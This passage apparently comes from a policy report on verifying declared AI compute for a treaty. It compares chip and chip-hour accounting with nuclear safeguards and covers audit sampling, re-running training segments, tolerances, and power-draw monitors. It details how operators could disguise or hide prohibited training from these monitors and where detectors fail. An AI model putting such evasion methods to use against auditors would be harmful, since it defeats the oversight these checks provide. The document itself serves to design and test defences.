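In some respects, chips are easier to account for than uranium. In his earlier study of nuclear verification, Baker noted that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively dispersed. Scher and colleagues estimate that one Taiwanese company makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. An inspector at the factory could record chips before any operator could omit them from its accounts. Chips already in use are harder to account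 for. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

The main weakness is that a chip count reveals little about how the chips are used. A state that wants plutonium for a bomb has to take it out of the can, which leaves the can short. But a chip used for a day on a prohibited training run is still in its rack with the right serial number, so the chip balance closes exactly.

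Computing also leaves no stock to remeasure. Inspectors who miss an empty plutonium container this year may still find it next year, but an auditor who arrives in April cannot recount the chip-hours used in January, because only the records and results remain. Repeating some of the declared work on other chips can partly substitute for a recount, but only if the operator has kept the code and data.

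The trained models are no easier to keep track of. A developer can copy a model's weights and move the copy elsewhere while the original stays in place, so an inventory of models would show nothing missing. A secret training run also releases nothing like the particles that revealed undeclared nuclear work in Iran, and Baker found no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI.

The goal amount is also less stable for computing than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but better algorithms keep raising what a developer can achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the treaty's technical body change the limits and would also restrict research into better training methods. If the limit fell to a tenth of its original value, M would fall to 28,000 chip-hours, or 0.12 percent of the example data centre's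 time, which is more precise than any plausible estimate of utilisation.

Secrecy may be the hardest political problem. A full account of a training run contains the code and weights that make the model valuable, whereas a nuclear operator can tell inspectors how much plutonium a can holds without revealing how to build anything. Scher and Thiergart regard access to code as a major drawback of activity registers, and expect that governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The draft treaty offers supervised access and forbids inspectors to take data away. Baker and colleagues prefer secure computers that would run agreed tests and release little more than a pass or a fail, though they think the security features in today's AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough.

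Customers also have information they want to keep private, and Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies offer not to retain users' data at all. They estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it, so the obstacle is privacy rather than expense. But if a company has deleted the requests, an auditor has little evidence to check the 16 million chip-hours the company says it used to answer them.

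### Reporting and audit duties at the end of 2026

Existing rules require much less than either balance. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a potential systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The example data centre could complete a run of that size in about ten days. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on developers volunteering their models for testing. Ansari's April 2026 review concludes that all three approaches depend on developers' self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

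Two American measures from later in 2026 concern the models more than the computing behind them. An executive order in June required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to models before release. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that this access would last up to thirty days. Officials could use that time to test a finished model, but they would not learn from the tests how many chip-hours went into it.

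*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

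The auditors have no deadline, and none of these commitments requires a company to declare its chips or chip-hours. An auditor could probably draw up a chip balance from purchase records and a count of the racks, but the company would first have to agree to include that in the audit.

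## Checking declared AI workloads by sampling and measurement

An auditor who doubts an operator's chip-hour balance can pick workload records at random and check them against other evidence. The sampling formula that inspectors use for containers works here too. Each item is a *server-hour*, the record of what one server did during one hour, and a defect is a record that omits prohibited work the server did in that hour.

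### How many records to check

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company runs 12,500 servers with eight chips each for 720 hours, so there are N = 9 million server-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one server-hour amounts to

x = 8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.152 × 10¹⁹ operations

To hide a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the company has to falsify about 868,000 records, or 9.6 percent of the total. The chance that 30 random checks miss all of them is 0.9035³⁰, or just under 5 percent. The IAEA's more conservative approximation gives 32 checks. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 percent chance of detection.

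| Operations hidden | Records falsified | Checks needed if each one recognises a false record | Checks needed if each one does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 868,000 | 30 | 61 |
| 10²⁴ | 86,800 | 310 | 620 |
| 10²³ | 8,680 | 3,105 | 6,211 |

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1 percent of its records.

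The result is sensitive to x. The draft treaty's estimate of 281,000 chip-hours for 10²⁴ operations implies chips about two and a half times as fast as those in the example. At that speed the company could hide 10²⁵ operations in 351,000 server-hours, and the auditor would need 76 checks instead of 30. An auditor who doesn't know how fast the hidden work ran should plan for the fastest plausible rate.

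The checks themselves seem to need little hardware. If each check means repeating one server-hour of work, an auditor with one similar server could do 30 checks in 30 hours. The 3,105 checks would take one server about four months, or 13 servers about ten days.

These sample sizes are valid only if the company commits to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. It can do this by depositing a *hash* of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The auditor must also avoid revealing the selection too early. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that if an auditor announces a fixed number of choices during a training run, the company knows after the last choice that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment of the run an independent chance of selection.

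The list must also cover every hour of every server, including idle hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record all network traffic in and out of a computing cluster, as evidence that nothing undeclared ran on it. The proposal does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

The last column of the table assumes that the check on each record succeeds or fails by chance, independently of the others. If the check always recognises some disguises and never recognises others, a company that knows which ones it misses will use one of them, and 6,000 checks will be no more likely to catch it than 60.

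### Re-running a declared segment

An auditor can repeat some of the declared work on other chips, much as a nuclear inspector remeasures a container. If the auditor has the weights from the start of a short training segment and the data in the order used, the re-run should end with weights very close to the original's. The auditor needs the starting weights because each complete training run of a model begins from random numbers, so no two end with the same weights.

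Nguyen and colleagues tested this with segments of 50 training steps. The trainer saves the weights at the start and end of each segment and commits to hashes of them. A verifier then re-runs ten random segments. In some test runs, part of the record described training that had never taken place. When the invented part made up a tenth of the run, between 31 and 49 percent of runs passed, depending on the type of model, compared with the 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) expected from the formula. When it made up half, none passed. By the same formula, a verifier needs to re-run 29 segments for a 95 percent chance of catching a run that is one-tenth invented, which is close to the 30 checks above.

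The experiment also showed why an auditor can't rely on the trainer's reported statistics. Three automated detectors given only those statistics did little better than chance at telling these invented records from honest ones.

The models were tiny, with at most 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their records to pass a re-run.

### Why honest re-runs do not match exactly

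Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the chip model, the software version and how many requests the server is processing together.

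An auditor can allow for this with a *tolerance*, a difference below which a re-run counts as a match. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments or at a small fixed minimum, whichever was higher. For their image-recognition model, the tolerance varied from 5 to 84 percent of the distance that the weights moved during a segment. In one case, only 35 of a segment's 50 steps were genuine, but the segment passed because its error was 58 percent and the tolerance was 65 percent. The same check also rejected about 3 percent of honest runs of that model.

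*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that errors grow with the length of the re-run, so shorter segments keep them smaller. It also reports that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, errors in checks on *inference* (running a finished model for users) were too large for a meaningful guarantee. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), the operator and the auditor fix the tolerance and the way of measuring the difference when the operator commits to the record, so neither side can later adjust them to suit the result.

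For inference, the auditor may not need a tolerance. Cankaya found that repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, weights, software, number of requests processed together and division of work among chips were the same, except for a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the output of four types of Nvidia chip running a small language model. This suggests that the errors reported in *Trusting What You Cannot See* come largely from unrecorded conditions rather than from 16-bit arithmetic. These conditions are easy to record, because only the number of requests changes constantly, and it is one whole number per step.

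Exact matching makes the check close to conclusive for inference. Cankaya did not test training, where some common software still adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and an agreement could require developers to use them.

### What a re-run reveals, and to whom

A re-run needs the code, data and weights that companies want to keep secret. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The company would load its files there, and the auditor would see only the outcome of the check.

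A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to hand over any files, because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs. The method is far too slow at present. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 41 days to prove a single answer of 2,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) from a mid-sized model.

Even a perfect match between the re-run and the record shows only that the declared work gives the declared result, not that the server did nothing else in that hour. If the operator declared the server idle, the auditor has nothing to re-run. In both cases, the auditor needs evidence of what the chips were physically doing.

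### Measuring power from outside

Chips report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to distinguish training from other work on nine types of chip, with 98.2 percent accuracy and a 3.06 percent false alarm rate. For the disguised training that was hardest to detect, the detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent. But software under the operator's control collects the readings, so the operator could falsify them, just as a nuclear operator could tamper with a scale that inspectors borrow. The results hold only if special hardware prevents this.

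A current probe owned by the auditor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

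They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for when training updates the weights raised that to at least 98 percent. Hiding training was possible, but the disguises slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

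Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. Another made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of cases but missed one hidden training run entirely. The two studies used different equipment and signal processing, which may explain some of these errors, but an auditor would face such differences too.

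Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The auditor records the current while the chip does the operator's declared work, and a program then flags anything that looks different. On 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of training, including five kinds of disguised training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

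As a continuous monitor, the program raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of one kind of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only about half an hour of that work was inference. It produced no false alarms, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour during inference. The study used a single small model and did not test disguises adapted to the detector.

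The method depends heavily on what the reference recordings contain. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all idle time, which an auditor would notice immediately. When the recordings included training, the monitor treated training as normal and raised no alarm. Inspectors face the same danger if they estimate measurement error from an operator's past records and some of those records are false. Kimpson recommends that auditors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training. These tests can miss the fault, because a monitor that no longer detects disguised training may still detect open training.

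### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether such a meter could detect training, using only simulated power traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In the simulation, inference has no such rhythm.

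When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The most successful disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods.

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods into a running test, much like the sequential tests for nuclear material. The combined test caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs within a day and gave a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days. They also tested the disguises in real training runs of a small model, and the disguised runs needed 93 to 267 percent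 more computing to reach the same result.

These percentages depend on how well the simulation resembles a real site. The training part follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm. Small, permitted training runs could too, because the meter shows the rhythm of a run but not what the run is for.

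### What to do with the alarms

The example company's 100,000 chips run for 72 million chip-hours in a month. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a monitor on each chip would produce about eight million false alarms. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different, but even a thousandth of it would produce too many alarms to investigate one by one. Looking only at the 30 sampled server-hours would not solve the problem either, since those 240 chip-hours would still produce about 27 false alarms.

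Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, and a nested plan seems the natural way to investigate it. The auditor would use the power monitor as a quick test on many records and re-run the declared work as a precise test on a few. For a flagged hour, the auditor could repeat the declared work, record the current drawn and check whether the odd pattern returns. If it does, the declared work probably caused it.

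Power recordings can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered the design and even the weights of AI models from similar physical signals. The probe in their own experiment took ten million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with a small fraction of them. Limiting the auditor to fewer readings per second would presumably reveal less about the model.

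### Would averaging many small mismatches help?

Nuclear inspectors use the D statistic to detect losses too small to show up in any single item. An auditor of computing might be able to do the same, depending on what they compare.

The closest existing equivalent is a method by Karvonen and colleagues, which re-runs an answer with the same random numbers and scores each token by how far the provider's choice is from the verifier's. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, so one token provides little evidence, but the average over many is informative. If a provider secretly used a cheaper, heavily compressed model, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish its output almost perfectly. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Averaging is unnecessary if the auditor can match outputs bit for bit, because an honest provider's output would then show no differences and a single mismatch would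 be enough to reveal a change.

This score shows that something about the computation was wrong, but it does not measure how much computing is missing. For that, the auditor needs a difference in hours or energy. Suppose the example company finishes the declared work in 54 minutes of every hour and spends the other six on a hidden run. Over 9 million server-hours, this is enough for slightly more than 10²⁵ operations. All the declared results are genuine, so a re-run reproduces them. But the auditor can time the re-run and calculate

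D = N × average of (declared time − auditor's time)

If random variation in the timing has a standard deviation of six minutes, no single record will look suspicious. But over 40 records, the random error in D is about 142,000 server-hours, while the hidden run took 900,000. Inspectors could easily detect the run from the average if random error were the only problem.

The auditor's server may also be consistently faster or slower than the company's, and checking more records will not reduce that error. The error's standard deviation can be no more than about 3 percent for a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Detecting 10²³ operations would require a standard deviation of 0.03 percent, which seems unachievable.

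To estimate these errors, the auditor would need pairs of measurements, just as nuclear inspectors do. The company's servers and the auditor's could run the same known work under supervision. The pairs should come from many sessions and servers. Kimpson found that a reference from a few minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same type of work on other days, compared with 11 percent later in that session. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of chip, the wider spread hid the smallest deviations in one of their three models. The verifier could detect those deviations again when it used the same type of chip as the provider.

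Energy is a less promising basis for D. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computing a chip's total energy use could conceal. They measured Nvidia A100 chips with the chips' own counters, not an outside meter. Even within one number format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, depending on conditions the operator controls. An operator can keep the resulting error in the same direction all month, so it does not average out, and past pairs from honest work would not show how large it could become.

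They therefore calculated a worst case instead of a standard deviation. If the auditor knows only the energy total and the number format of the declared work, the hidden work could be as much as 116 percent of what the chip can do in that format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity without changing the energy total. Re-running the declared work lowers the worst case to 34 percent, but only if the auditor also knows the chip's clock speed, which no outside instrument can yet measure. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the worst case falls to 5.9 percent.

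If that last figure held for the example company, whose chips could each do perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, 5.9 percent of a month's capacity would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An energy total alone therefore could not rule out the hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, even on the most favourable assumptions.
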